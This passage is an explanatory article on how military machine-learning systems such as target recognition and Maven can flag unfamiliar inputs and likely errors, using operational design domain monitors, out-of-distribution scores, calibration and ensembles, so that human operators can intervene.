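# Detecting corner cases and high-stakes situations in military AI so that human operators can intervene

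## What are corner cases and high-stakes situations, and where can a human intervene?

Armed forces use machine learning to find and rank targets in imagery, steer vehicles and weapons, and summarise intelligence. Developers collect examples, such as photographs of tanks labelled "tank", and an algorithm adjusts a model until its outputs fit them. The model can work very well on inputs that resemble the examples and badly on others. A corner case is a rare input, or a rare combination of conditions, for which nobody adequately built or tested the system. A high-stakes situation is one in which a wrong decision would cause grave or irreversible harm, even if the input is familiar. The usual safeguard is a person who can stop the system's output from turning into an action. That person needs to know which cases to look at and be able to intervene in them.

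### Four kinds of military system

Target-recognition software marks objects of military interest in camera or radar images. The best-known example comes from Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017. Its computer-vision models label possible targets in satellite and drone video, and each one appears in a yellow box on the user's screen, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from CSIS, a Washington think tank. The accuracy of such models depends heavily on conditions. Kyiv Independent's *Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* cites 2024 figures from Bloomberg, according to which soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven's software did so about 60% of the time, and about 30% in snow. The software has changed since those figures were published.

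Decision-support software gathers evidence and recommends actions to the people who decide. Maven Smart System, for which the company Palantir is the main contractor, shows Maven's detections on a map with data from many other sources. In the same interface, a user can pick a target, compare the weapons that could reach it by time, distance and fuel, order the strike and watch the result. The United States used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. CSIS also quotes an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 people with the system matched the output of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000. Taken at face value, this means each person produced a hundred times as much, with a hundredth of the human attention available for each target. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British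 defence institute RUSI, lists China, Russia, Ukraine and the UK among the other countries whose militaries use AI in targeting work.

Autonomous vehicles and weapons carry out actions themselves. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists the Phalanx gun, which defends ships at close range, the Aegis and Patriot air-defence systems, and Harpy-class loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target. Under defined conditions, each can select and engage targets without a person firing every shot. Most of these designs predate modern machine learning, but they raise the same problem of how a person can oversee a fast machine.

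In Maven Smart System, large language models, which developers train on very broad collections of text, answer analysts' questions in ordinary language, look for patterns across thousands of detections and propose courses of action. Militaries also use them to translate. In Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional account of an AI-assisted strike, software translates an intercepted text message as containing the words "launching soon", which triggers an emergency protocol. The analyst does not speak the dialect, and the duty translator is unavailable. A mistranslation can be harder to notice than snow in a picture, because it can read as fluently as a correct translation.

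### Unfamiliar inputs

The drop in performance in snow is probably due to a distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it receives in use. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes several forms. In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, but the probability of each label given the input stays the same. The paper's example is a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The correct label for a truck is still "truck", but the pixels are different. In a label shift, the mix of labels changes, for instance because the enemy fields a decoy that was not in the training set. In a concept shift, the inputs look the same but the correct label changes. For example, a warehouse looks the same from above after an army hands it over to an aid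 agency, but it should no longer be labelled as military.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that differs materially from the training data. Such inputs can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. In December 2021, Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported a test described by Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force. An experimental program first received data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle, then from another sensor that looked for several missiles from nearly overhead. The program was right about 25% of the time, but its confidence was 90%. This is an official's anecdote without a sample size, and because the angle and the number of missiles changed together, it doesn't show which change caused the errors. It does show that a model's confidence may not fall when its accuracy does.

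Collecting more data helps only up to a point. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), written for the US Air Force, observes that data on rare events are very hard to gather, and that data on events that have not yet happened can come only from simulation. Military users have a further difficulty. Defense One points out that hardly anyone can photograph Chinese or Russian surface-to-air missiles from every angle, as anyone can with pedestrians.

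Engineers define the conditions in which a system is supposed to work, such as terrain, weather, sensor, altitude and time of day. This definition is called the operational design domain (ODD). In 2026, Air Force Times quoted a Ukrainian weapon maker who gave a brief ODD when he called autonomous targeting effective for "massive offensive operations, where targets are not camouflaged".

An input can be inside the operational design domain (ODD) and still be out-of-distribution. Hodge and colleagues use the example of a traffic-sign detector for cars sold in Europe. A check against the ODD's stated conditions would catch a Chinese sign, which is outside the ODD. It would pass a rare European sign, even though the model may never have learned that sign because only a few training images contain it.

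The most exact definition of a corner case comes from civil aviation. *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, from the European Union's aviation safety regulator (EASA), defines a corner case as a situation that is rare on at least two parameters of the ODD at once, and an edge case as one that is rare on a single parameter. If a tank detector's training data contain little snow and few steep viewing angles, snow alone is an edge case, and snow seen from a steep angle is a corner case. Testing every combination is impractical, because ten parameters with five values each give almost ten million.

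EASA also uses the category "novelty" for an input that satisfies every listed parameter of the ODD but belongs outside it because the list is missing a parameter. Suppose the tank detector's ODD covers weather, altitude and sensor, but nobody thought to include camouflage. A tank under a camouflage net would then be a novelty, and a monitor that checks the listed parameters would not flag it.

Researchers on driverless cars disagree on whether a corner case has to matter to the driver. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) defines an observation x with label y as a corner case if and only if P(x, y) ≈ 0, where P is the distribution of the training data. This definition makes corner cases relative to a dataset, so fog stops being one once the dataset contains enough images of it. *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous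 Driving* (Bolte, Bär and colleagues, 2019) instead requires a relevant object, in a relevant location, that the system cannot predict. It excludes an aircraft that suddenly enters the top of the camera image, because the aircraft is unpredictable but rarely matters to the driver.

### Unfamiliarity and stakes are separate

For military purposes it is better to keep importance out of the definition. Schmidt and colleagues list among the older driving categories a "novel scenario", absent from the training data but with no added risk of collision, and a "risky scenario", present in the training data and dangerous all the same. So the two properties come apart even on the road. The same happens in war, as these invented cases illustrate:

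| | Little harm if the output is wrong | Grave or irreversible harm if the output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | A clear daytime image of a truck, in a routine traffic count | A clear image of a building on a target list, which has since become a school |
| **Unfamiliar input** | A strange cloud formation at the edge of a survey photograph | A vehicle half under snow, perhaps a tank and perhaps an ambulance, in a strike request |

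The school is the troubling example because nothing in the image is odd, so a detector of odd images would not flag it. The evidence of the mistake is in a record or a note instead. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes such a missed note in the 2026 Iran war. The cloud formation poses the opposite problem, since a detector may flag it and waste somebody's time.

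In targeting, almost every output is high-stakes, so a system that flagged cases by stakes alone, ignoring unfamiliarity, would flag nearly everything and would not help the reviewer choose which cases deserve extra time. The same rule would work in a traffic count, where few outputs are high-stakes.

### Where a person can act

People can approve each action before it happens, which military writers call having a human "in the loop". *Building the Tech Coalition*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes this workflow in Maven Smart System, where software helps soldiers identify and choose a target and the chain of command must approve the request before a strike. Similarly, at Level 1 of EASA's aviation scheme, the software supports the user, who makes every decision and carries out every action. A flag is most likely to lead to intervention in this arrangement,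 because nothing happens until a person responds. But that person may have little time. In Airwars' story, an analyst has three minutes to review the evidence on a man whom an algorithm has scored seven out of ten for likely membership of the enemy army. He runs out of time, skips the rest of the file and confirms the score.

A person can instead be "on the loop", supervising a system that acts by itself and keeping the power to stop it. Crews can run air-defence systems this way when missiles arrive too fast for anyone to approve each shot. At EASA's Level 2, the software may select and implement actions while the user keeps full oversight and can override it at any moment. At Level 3A, the software has full authority, under remote monitoring. Unlike with approval, the action goes ahead if the supervisor does nothing, so the supervisor has to receive and understand a flag before the system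 fires.

Finally, people can set limits beforehand, such as an area, a time window or a class of target. A loitering munition that has lost its radio link operates on such limits alone. Nobody sees the individual case, so a flag can only trigger a fallback that somebody designed earlier, such as holding fire. The limits also cover only the conditions that planners thought to write down, which by definition exclude novelties in EASA's sense. Many weapons, including ones under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, combine limits set in advance with human approval or supervision.

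### From a flag to a stopped error

A flag is any signal that a person should examine a case before anyone acts on the system's output. A flagging method's detection rate is the share of bad cases it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of good cases it flags. Judging a method requires both rates, since a method that flags everything has a detection rate of 100% but also a false-alarm rate of 100%. Hodge and colleagues therefore want engineers to specify a false-alarm rate of X% at a detection rate of Y%, rather than vaguely demand a robust detector.

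Even a good pair of numbers describes only the start of the process. To stop an error by way of a flag, four things have to happen in order:

1. The system flags the case.
2. The person notices the flag in time.
3. The person recognises that the output is wrong.
4. The person has the authority and the means to stop the action.

The end-to-end catch rate is the share of a system's errors that people stop before harm. For errors that people catch through flags, it is a product of conditional probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps succeeded:

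P(stopped) = P(flagged) × P(noticed in time | flagged) × P(recognised | flagged, noticed) × P(able to stop | flagged, noticed, recognised)

With invented but fairly high values of 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.9, the product is about 0.45. Out of 100 errors, the system flags 80, and the operator notices 72 of those in time, recognises about 50 as errors and stops about 45. More than half get through, although no single step looks bad. A perfect detector would raise the catch rate to 0.57 if the other values stayed the same. Raising recognition from 0.7 to 0.9 instead would bring it slightly higher, to 0.58.

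This arithmetic is simplified, because the steps affect one another. A more sensitive detector usually raises more false alarms, and an operator who sees many false alarms may notice fewer of the real ones. An image that is hard for the model may also be hard for the operator, which lowers recognition in the cases the detector is meant to find. Recognition also depends on the operator having some independent idea of the right answer. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, an Air Force official named Cropsey argues that operators can check an AI's work in narrow uses, where they still have a fair intuition of what the results should look like. The analyst with the intercepted message has no such intuition, because he cannot read the original, so he cannot check the translation.

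The formula also leaves out errors that people catch without a flag. If the operator in the example finds 1 in 10 of the 20 unflagged errors, the total rises from about 45 to about 47. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output or to miss what it did not flag, despite contrary evidence, tends to shrink that small addition. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that it erodes a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system. Failing to act because no prompt came is an omission error. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, a talk on regulatory review, attributes this error to reviewers treating the absence of a prompt as evidence, even where it reflects only the limits of detection.

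Experience does not reliably prevent automation bias. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* recounts a 1998 finding by Mosier and colleagues that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. Research on mammograms, however, suggested that less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow an AI's recommendation. An operator who comes to rely on flags may look less carefully at everything else, in which case a new detector adds to the 45 and takes away from the 2.

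## How can a system detect unfamiliar inputs and conditions?

Software can flag unfamiliar situations by checking the conditions around the sensor, such as altitude, speed and weather, or by checking the input itself for signs that it differs from the training data. Condition checks are simple and easy to explain to an operator, but they cover only the conditions somebody thought to list. Input checks can react to things nobody listed, but engineers find them much harder to set.

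### Turning a written ODD into limits

A written operational design domain (ODD) may specify low altitude, moderate speed and a camera that points straight down. A runtime monitor, which watches a system in use and raises a flag when some condition holds, needs numerical limits and a sensor to measure each quantity. *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*, by Torens, Gupta and colleagues, describes this conversion for a drone project at the German Aerospace Center (DLR). An engineer enters the permitted altitude as 20 to 50 metres, with warning bounds at 25 and 45 metres, and a program turns each bound into a rule that the monitor can run. At 46 metres the monitor would issue a warning, and at 51 metres it would report a violation.

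Someone still has to connect the rules to real measurements. The drone's log recorded altitude in millimetres above sea level, while the ODD used metres above the ground. The engineers had to match the two by hand and correct both the unit and the offset. If they made a mistake, the monitor would still run normally but would check the wrong values.

An operational design domain (ODD) can include conditions that no single sensor on a drone measures, such as cloudiness or an urban environment. Engineers can sometimes define such a condition through things they can measure, for example light rain through droplet size and rainfall rate. Where no suitable sensor exists, or where one fails, the system cannot establish whether it is inside its ODD, and Torens, Gupta and their co-authors conclude that nobody can then safely use the machine-learning component. A military opponent can cause this problem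 by jamming satellite navigation, which removes the position data that checks of altitude and area often depend on.

Engineers can also use an algorithm to learn the limits of a system's operational design domain (ODD). In *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models*, Torfah and Seshia (2022) propose a monitor that learns to predict from a sequence of observations whether a system is about to leave its ODD. They tested it in an autonomous driving case study. Early warning matters most to a person supervising a fast system "on the loop". However, a learned monitor can itself encounter situations unlike its training examples.

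### The DLR flight tests

The same DLR project tested whether such limits separate good performance from bad. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) reports on flights from October 2022, in which a drone stood in for an air taxi that must not land while anyone is on the landing pad. A neural network searched images from the drone's onboard camera for people. The tests used mannequins so that nobody had to stand under the drone.

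The engineers set the ODD from their training data and their own judgement. It allowed altitudes of 20 to 50 metres, speeds of up to 10 metres per second, camera angles within 10 degrees of vertical, and a small part of one airfield. They limited altitude because a person covers fewer pixels from higher up, speed because it can blur the picture, and camera angle because tilting the camera changes a person's outline. The limit on area kept the background plain and consistent by excluding the trees, cars and houses beyond the airfield.

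The drone flew the same waypoints twelve times. On six of the flights, the team deliberately broke at least one limit by flying too low, too high or too fast, or by tilting the camera at 45 degrees. The team collected 6,993 images and labelled a random 587 of them by hand, which gave 684 objects. They counted a detection as correct if the area shared by the network's box and the hand-drawn box was at least half of the total area the two boxes covered.

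Over all flights, the network's precision was 0.74, so about a quarter of its detections were wrong. Its recall was 0.51, so it missed about half of the mannequins. On images inside the ODD, precision rose to 0.96 and recall to 0.87. A few limits on altitude, speed and angle therefore identified most of the conditions in which the network did badly, and they required no knowledge of how the network works.

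However, the size of the improvement depends on the test design. Half of the flights were outside the limits, some of them far outside, and a drone that rarely left the limits would gain much less. Torens and colleagues also don't report how many correct detections the limits would have discarded, so the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates can't be calculated from their results. The background was always the same airfield in good daylight. The monitor was not connected to the autopilot. The proposed design gives the pilot a warning light, a count of the images the monitor rejected in the last 30 seconds, and a constant view of the picture, and the pilot decides what to do.

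For the last flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a sensor fault. The flight stayed within every limit on altitude, speed and angle, so the ODD monitor alone would have accepted the blurred images. A separate monitor measured each image's brightness, colour saturation, contrast and share of edge pixels. Only the share of edge pixels revealed the fault. It never exceeded 0.01 in the blurred images and never fell below 0.1 in the others. However, the engineers knew which fault they had created, and they would have missed it if they had chosen only the other three properties.

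Hodge and colleagues give other examples of unfamiliar data that comes from the platform, not the scene, such as a worn sensor mounting that has begun to vibrate, or a module that reports a temperature in Celsius when the system assumes Fahrenheit. Checking separately for every possible fault is impractical, so engineers want a general measure of how far an input is from the training data.

### Scoring how unfamiliar an input is

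Most OOD detectors use a neural network's internal values to compute a score for each input. Engineers choose a threshold, and the system flags every input whose score falls on the wrong side of it. Detectors differ in what the score measures.

Suppose that a classifier has learned to tell tanks, trucks and armoured personnel carriers apart. It then receives a picture of a self-propelled howitzer, which has tracks, a turret and a long gun, much like a tank. The classifier has no label for howitzers, so any answer it gives will be wrong. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

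The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP). For each label i, the network computes a raw number f_i(x), called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the detector takes the largest:

MSP(x) = max_i exp(f_i(x)) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x))

The probabilities should be more evenly spread when the object fits none of the labels. If the howitzer's logits are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5, its largest probability is 0.41, so a threshold of 0.9 flags it. But its logits might instead be 3, −3 and −4. An ordinary tank picture might have logits of 8, 2 and 1, which have the same gaps between them. Softmax depends only on these gaps, so the largest probability is 0.997 for both pictures, and the system labels the howitzer a tank without flagging it.

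The energy score keeps the information that softmax discards:

E(x) = −log Σ_j exp(f_j(x))

The energy score measures how strongly the picture matches all the labels taken together, instead of how far one label leads the others. Familiar pictures have low energy. The tank picture scores −8.0 and the howitzer picture −3.0, so a threshold of −5 separates them. If the howitzer picture happens to produce logits as large as a tank's, the energy score also fails to detect it.

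Other detectors look at an earlier stage of the network. Before it computes logits, the network describes each picture with a list of numbers called features, and the picture becomes a point in a "feature space" where similar pictures should lie close together. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a new point z lies from the average μ_c of each known class c, and keeps the smallest result:

D(x) = min_c √[(z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (z − μ_c)]

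Here Σ_c is the covariance, which describes how much the features of that class normally vary, separately and together. Mahalanobis distance gives a deviation more weight in a direction where the class hardly varies. In an example with two features that vary independently, the standard deviations among tanks are 1.0 for the first feature and 0.2 for the second. A familiar tank lies 1.5 units from the average tank on the first feature and 0.1 on the second, while the howitzer lies 0.5 and 1.0 units away. By ordinary distance, the howitzer is closer to the average tank, at 1.1 against 1.5. By Mahalanobis distance, the howitzer is 5.0 away and the familiar tank only 1.6, so a threshold of 3 flags only the howitzer, provided that no other class is nearer to it.

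This method assumes that each class forms a single cloud around its average. If the training set contains tanks in summer and tanks in snow, they may form two clouds with an empty gap between them, and the average falls in the gap. Nearest-neighbour distance avoids the assumption:

d_k(x) = ‖z − z_(k)‖

where z_(k) is the k-th closest training example. An input is unfamiliar if even its closest relatives in the training data are far away. A point in the gap between the summer and winter tanks gets a high score here and a low Mahalanobis distance. The price is that the system has to store features of the training examples and search through them for each new input, which can be a burden on a small drone.

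Reconstruction error works without class labels. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input into a short code and then tries to rebuild the input from it. With x̂ for the rebuilt picture and n for the number of pixels, the score is the average squared difference:

R(x) = (1/n) Σ_i (x_i − x̂_i)²

An autoencoder trained only on familiar images should reconstruct unfamiliar ones poorly. The howitzer is a difficult case for this method too, because most of the image consists of tracks, hull and turret, which appeared often in the training images.

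Outlier exposure changes the training instead of the score. Developers add pictures that belong to none of the classes and train the network to spread its probabilities evenly over them. The training minimises

L(p(x), y) + λ L(p(x̃), U)

where L is the usual penalty for a wrong prediction (cross-entropy), x is a normal example with label y, x̃ is an outlier, U gives every label the same probability, and λ sets how much the outliers count. With three vehicle types, the target for each outlier is one third per label. The hope is that the network will treat new unfamiliar objects in the same way as the outliers it practised on. That seems likelier for a howitzer if the outliers included other tracked vehicles than if they were all ships.

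### Measuring a detector

Researchers usually summarise a detector's performance by its AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The AUROC equals the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen unfamiliar input as more suspicious than a randomly chosen familiar one. A perfect detector scores 100%, and random guessing scores 50%. A detector that scores below 50% tends to rate familiar inputs as more suspicious than unfamiliar ones.

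Suppose that four familiar pictures have energy scores of −8.0, −7.5, −6.0 and −4.0, and four unfamiliar ones have −5.0, −3.0, −2.5 and −1.9. The unfamiliar picture has the higher energy in 15 of the 16 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 94%. An operator, however, works with one threshold. To detect at least 95% of the unfamiliar pictures, the system must flag all four, since three would be only 75%. The threshold must therefore be just below −5.0, where the system also flags the familiar picture at −4.0. The detector's false-alarm rate at 95% detection is thus 25%, which sounds much worse than its AUROC of 94%.

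Many papers use a similar name for a different measure, the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass when the threshold is set to let 95% of *familiar* inputs pass. Readers have to check which measure a paper uses before comparing two detectors.

### Results on radar images

Synthetic-aperture radar builds a picture from the echoes that a moving antenna receives, and it works at night and through cloud. The standard public test for recognising vehicles in such pictures is MSTAR, a 1990s dataset of ten types of land vehicle. In *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, Inkawhich (2023), of the US Air Force Research Laboratory, used MSTAR to study the common military problem of having only a handful of labelled pictures of each target.

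Inkawhich first trained a network to extract features from about 100,000 unlabelled radar pictures, 90% of which showed ships and none of which showed MSTAR vehicles. He then trained a small classifier on seven of the ten MSTAR types, with between 1 and 25 labelled pictures of each, and kept the other three types as the unfamiliar vehicles. One version of the classifier had ordinary training. The other also used the unlabelled pictures, mostly of ships, for outlier exposure. Both flagged inputs by maximum softmax probability, after dividing the logits by 100 so that the scores would not bunch up near 1. With 25 labelled pictures per type, and averaged over 250 runs, the AUROC was as follows:

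| Unfamiliar input | Ordinary training | With outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| The three other MSTAR vehicle types | 82% | 84% |
| Simulated radar pictures with three kinds of background | 53–68% | 87–97% |
| Handwritten digits | 22% | 96% |
| Random noise | 21% | 99.5% |

After ordinary training, the network did badly on inputs that should be easy to reject. It gave a handwritten digit a more confident score than a real, known vehicle in 78% of comparisons. Inkawhich calls this surprising and leaves the explanation to later work. Outlier exposure almost eliminated the problem, but it added only two percentage points in the hard case, where the unfamiliar vehicle resembles the known ones. This is probably because a network trained to reject ships learns to reject things that look nothing like a land vehicle, but learns little about how land vehicles differ from one another.

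More labelled data helped with the hard case, unfamiliar vehicles. After outlier exposure, the AUROC for these vehicles was 56% with one picture per type, barely above the 50% expected from chance, and 76% with ten. But armed forces most need the detector for rare or new equipment, which they have the fewest pictures of.

Inkawhich then took the classifier, which had learned from images taken at an elevation of 17 degrees, and tested it on the same types of vehicle at 30 degrees. The scores of these known vehicles fell so far that they overlapped with those of the unfamiliar vehicles. A threshold strict enough to catch the unfamiliar vehicles would also flag most of the known ones at the new angle, and a looser threshold would miss many unfamiliar ones. In a related test with four vehicle types, the classifier was still right about 81% of the time at 30 degrees, so many of the extra flags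 would fall on correct classifications. Stronger networks may have narrowed the overlap since 2023. In supplementary tests, Inkawhich raised classification accuracy by training the feature extractor differently, but he did not report the effect on OOD detection.

*Reconstruction-based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Short-Range FMCW Radar* (Kahya, Yavuz and Steinbach, 2023) shows that even different kinds of object can cause problems. The researchers trained an autoencoder on radar frames of people walking indoors, with each frame showing the distance and speed of whatever moved. They tested it in four rooms not used in training, on 10,000 frames of people and 12,000 frames of other moving objects, including a fan, a toy car, swinging laundry and a robot vacuum cleaner.

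The best score, an energy computed from the autoencoder's compressed code, reached an AUROC of 90.7%, and the part of the network that computes it takes up only 641 kilobytes, small enough for a cheap device. The other scores in the comparison ranged from 8% to just under 90%. The set-up probably explains part of that spread, because the rival classifiers had only one class to learn, and scores based on comparing labels work poorly with a single class. All 12,000 unfamiliar frames also came from just eight kinds of object, so the test covered less variety than the number of frames suggests.

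Radar can also pick up micro-Doppler, the small frequency shifts that moving parts such as limbs or rotor blades produce. These shifts could in principle help to tell a bird from a drone. Kahya and colleagues found few studies of out-of-distribution detection with neural networks on any kind of radar, and the micro-Doppler comparison they mention used synthetic data.

### Maven's accuracy in changed conditions

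Project Maven gives some idea of what happens when a fielded system moves to new places, although the evidence is much rougher than in laboratory tests, where researchers can choose what is unfamiliar. Later accounts of Bloomberg's 2024 figures disagree about the conditions in which the software's accuracy fell from about 60% to about 30% or lower. Kyiv Independent mentions snow, while Military Times cites bad weather or poor visibility and attributes the numbers to Pentagon data. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) reports the fall below 30% in desert terrain such as western Iraq, where weather can change the landscape abruptly.

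All three credit Bloomberg, so they are not independent confirmations. They also omit how many pictures the figures are based on and how often the software marked things that were not targets. The figures are good evidence of a large drop, but its exact size and cause remain uncertain.

*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven*, says that special operators in Somalia, the first to receive Maven, found the software useless in 2017 and disconnected it. It later became more helpful, and during one raid an algorithm detected a person in the bushes whom every human screener had missed, but more than half of its detections were still wrong. According to another review, *Point, click, destroy*, models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan dropped to 30% in the Philippines, where people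 walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The algorithms also struggled with Ukrainian snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets.

The Philippine case is a covariate shift in which only the background changed. A limit on area, like the one that kept DLR's drone over its airfield, would have flagged the whole country without a sophisticated score. Weather data could do much the same for snow. When nearly every picture is unfamiliar for the same reason, one warning that the model is outside its ODD is also more useful than a flag on each picture. But the damaged tanks can appear in any weather and on any terrain that the ODD permits, so only a check on the picture itself might flag them.

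### Where detection fails

A classifier learns the features that separate its own classes. To tell tanks from trucks and personnel carriers, it may need only tracks and a large gun, not the details that distinguish a tank from a howitzer that resembles one. If the network discards those details before the detector computes its score, the howitzer and the tank have the same position in feature space, and no threshold can separate them. Training on more classes or on closely related outliers can force the network to keep more detail, but developers have to guess in advance which details will matter.

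Detectors can also fail in the opposite way, by flagging harmless changes. The known vehicles seen at a steeper angle in Inkawhich's test are one example. Infrared images provide many more, because a tank that has just been driven looks very different from the same tank after a cold night. A detector that measures unfamiliarity cannot distinguish changes that affect the system's answer from those that don't, so it may flag both. How much these false alarms matter depends on how rare real errors are, which is covered in the section on false alarms.

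Opponents can make detection harder with decoys and camouflage. A decoy is built to look like a familiar target, so a good one gets a normal score. Many systems score only objects they have already found, so a vehicle that blends into a treeline may never be scored or flagged. The Independent lists dense foliage and decoys among the things known to hinder Maven. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets on his front because "they are all still camouflaged". That is one manufacturer's estimate, but he had little reason to understate the technology's abilities.

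A system can also be wrong about an input that is familiar in every sense. The traffic-sign detector that Hogde and colleagues use as an example may fail to learn a sign because its developers tuned the training for the best overall score. Even a comparison with the training data might then fail to flag the sign. In the DLR tests, the network still missed 13% of the mannequins when altitude, speed and camera angle were all within their limits.

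## How can a system detect that its answer may be wrong?

An operator who receives a flag mainly wants to know whether the system's answer is wrong, and an unfamiliar input is only a clue to that. A model can be right about a picture unlike anything in its training data and wrong about an ordinary one. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, therefore argue that engineers should judge a runtime monitor by the errors it catches. They call the set of inputs on which a model is right its scope:

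D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

Here f(x) is the model's answer and Ω(x) is the correct one. A perfect monitor would flag exactly the inputs outside the scope. Retraining a model changes its scope, and therefore which inputs the monitor should flag.

In one example, a standard set of small photographs is brightened in steps. The model was right on 94% of the originals, 80% at double brightness, 55% at triple and 38% at quadruple. It is unclear at which step the pictures become out-of-distribution (OOD). A detector that rejected everything at double brightness would discard about four correct answers for each error it stopped.

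Guérin and colleagues then simulated a perfect OOD detector, using their knowledge of which dataset each picture came from. They tested it on 27 sets of unfamiliar pictures, with two networks for each set. When the unfamiliar pictures showed objects the model had no label for, the perfect detector still missed more than 7% of the model's errors in most tests. It missed more when the pictures were blurred, brightened or deliberately manipulated.

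Even the 7% depends on how many unfamiliar pictures the test contains. If a model errs on 6% of familiar pictures and on every unfamiliar one, a perfect OOD detector flags 10,000 of 10,600 errors, or 94%, in a test with 10,000 pictures of each kind. If the test has only 100 unfamiliar pictures and still has 10,000 familiar ones, the detector flags 100 of 700 errors, or 14%. Ordinary inputs account for a larger share of errors when corner cases are rarer.

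*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) supports a similar view, based on tests of 45 classifiers on eight datasets. The usual tests penalise a detector for flagging a familiar picture that the model got wrong. Without that penalty, the maximum softmax probability, the simplest of the OOD scores in the previous section, did about as well as newer methods or better. Some methods also came first on one classifier and nearly failed on another, so engineers need to test a monitor with the exact model it will guard.

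*Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, 2025) still suggests the older practice of verifying a correctness monitor by checking whether it recognises artificially altered data as out-of-distribution (OOD). This takes little work because engineers don't have to measure how often the model is right. But a monitor could pass the test and miss every error the model makes on familiar inputs.

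### Calibration

The most direct warning of an error would be low confidence from the model itself, if the number can be trusted. A model is calibrated when its confidence agrees with its accuracy:

P(correct | confidence = p) = p

If a calibrated model makes ten predictions with 90% confidence each, about nine should be right. The Air Force's experimental targeting program, which was right about 25% of the time at that confidence, would get two or three right. Ten predictions are too few to reveal a smaller calibration error, because even a perfectly calibrated model would get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time by chance.

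Researchers usually sort many predictions into bands of similar confidence and average the gaps:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |average confidence in band b − accuracy in band b|

The expected calibration error is the average gap between a system's confidence and its accuracy, with each confidence band weighted by its share of the predictions. Suppose a system makes ten predictions at 90% confidence and ten at 60%, and gets six right in each group. The gaps are 0.3 and 0, and each group holds half the predictions, so the error is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15.

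Good calibration doesn't necessarily help an operator find mistakes. In the first example, all ten predictions have the same score, so nothing distinguishes the wrong one. Conversely, a model that gives 60% to all its right answers and 50% to all its wrong ones is poorly calibrated, but a threshold of 55% would separate them perfectly. Flagging likely mistakes depends on how well the scores rank the answers. Calibration matters when someone has to decide whether even the best-ranked answers are good enough to use.

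Engineers can reduce overconfidence by dividing the network's raw scores, called logits, by a constant before applying softmax. They choose the constant using labelled examples that the model did not train on. With a constant of 3, the confidence for the tank and howitzer pictures in the previous section drops from 99.7% to 81%. The two pictures still have the same confidence, so the correction does not help distinguish between them. A constant chosen on summer images may also be wrong for images taken in snow.

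### Ensembles and conformal prediction

An ensemble is a group of models that developers train for the same task from different random starting points or on different parts of the data. They should agree where the data taught them all the same lesson, and may disagree elsewhere. One measure of disagreement is

H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m), with H(p) = −Σ_i p_i log₂ p_i

where p_m is the list of probabilities from model m, M is the number of models and p̄ is their average. H, the entropy, is zero when one label has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out.

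Suppose four models examine two pictures. For the first, each gives 50% to "tank" and 50% to "truck". For the second, two models give 100% to "tank" and two give 100% to "truck". The average is 50–50 both times, but the disagreement between the models is 0 bits for the first picture and 1 bit for the second. The first picture may be too blurred to identify the vehicle, in which case the operator needs a better one. The split over the second suggests that the models learned different rules, which give different answers for this picture.

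Running four models takes about four times as much computing as running one, which may be too much for a small drone. Models trained on the same data can also make the same mistake. If every training picture of a certain decoy was labeled "tank", all four models would probably label it a tank too.

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of a single one, and engineers choose how often the set should contain the correct label. A common version works as follows:

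1. Collect n labelled examples that the model did not train on.
2. For each, compute 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct label.
3. Sort these values and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the tolerated rate of failure. Call it q.
4. For a new input, return every label whose probability is at least 1 − q.

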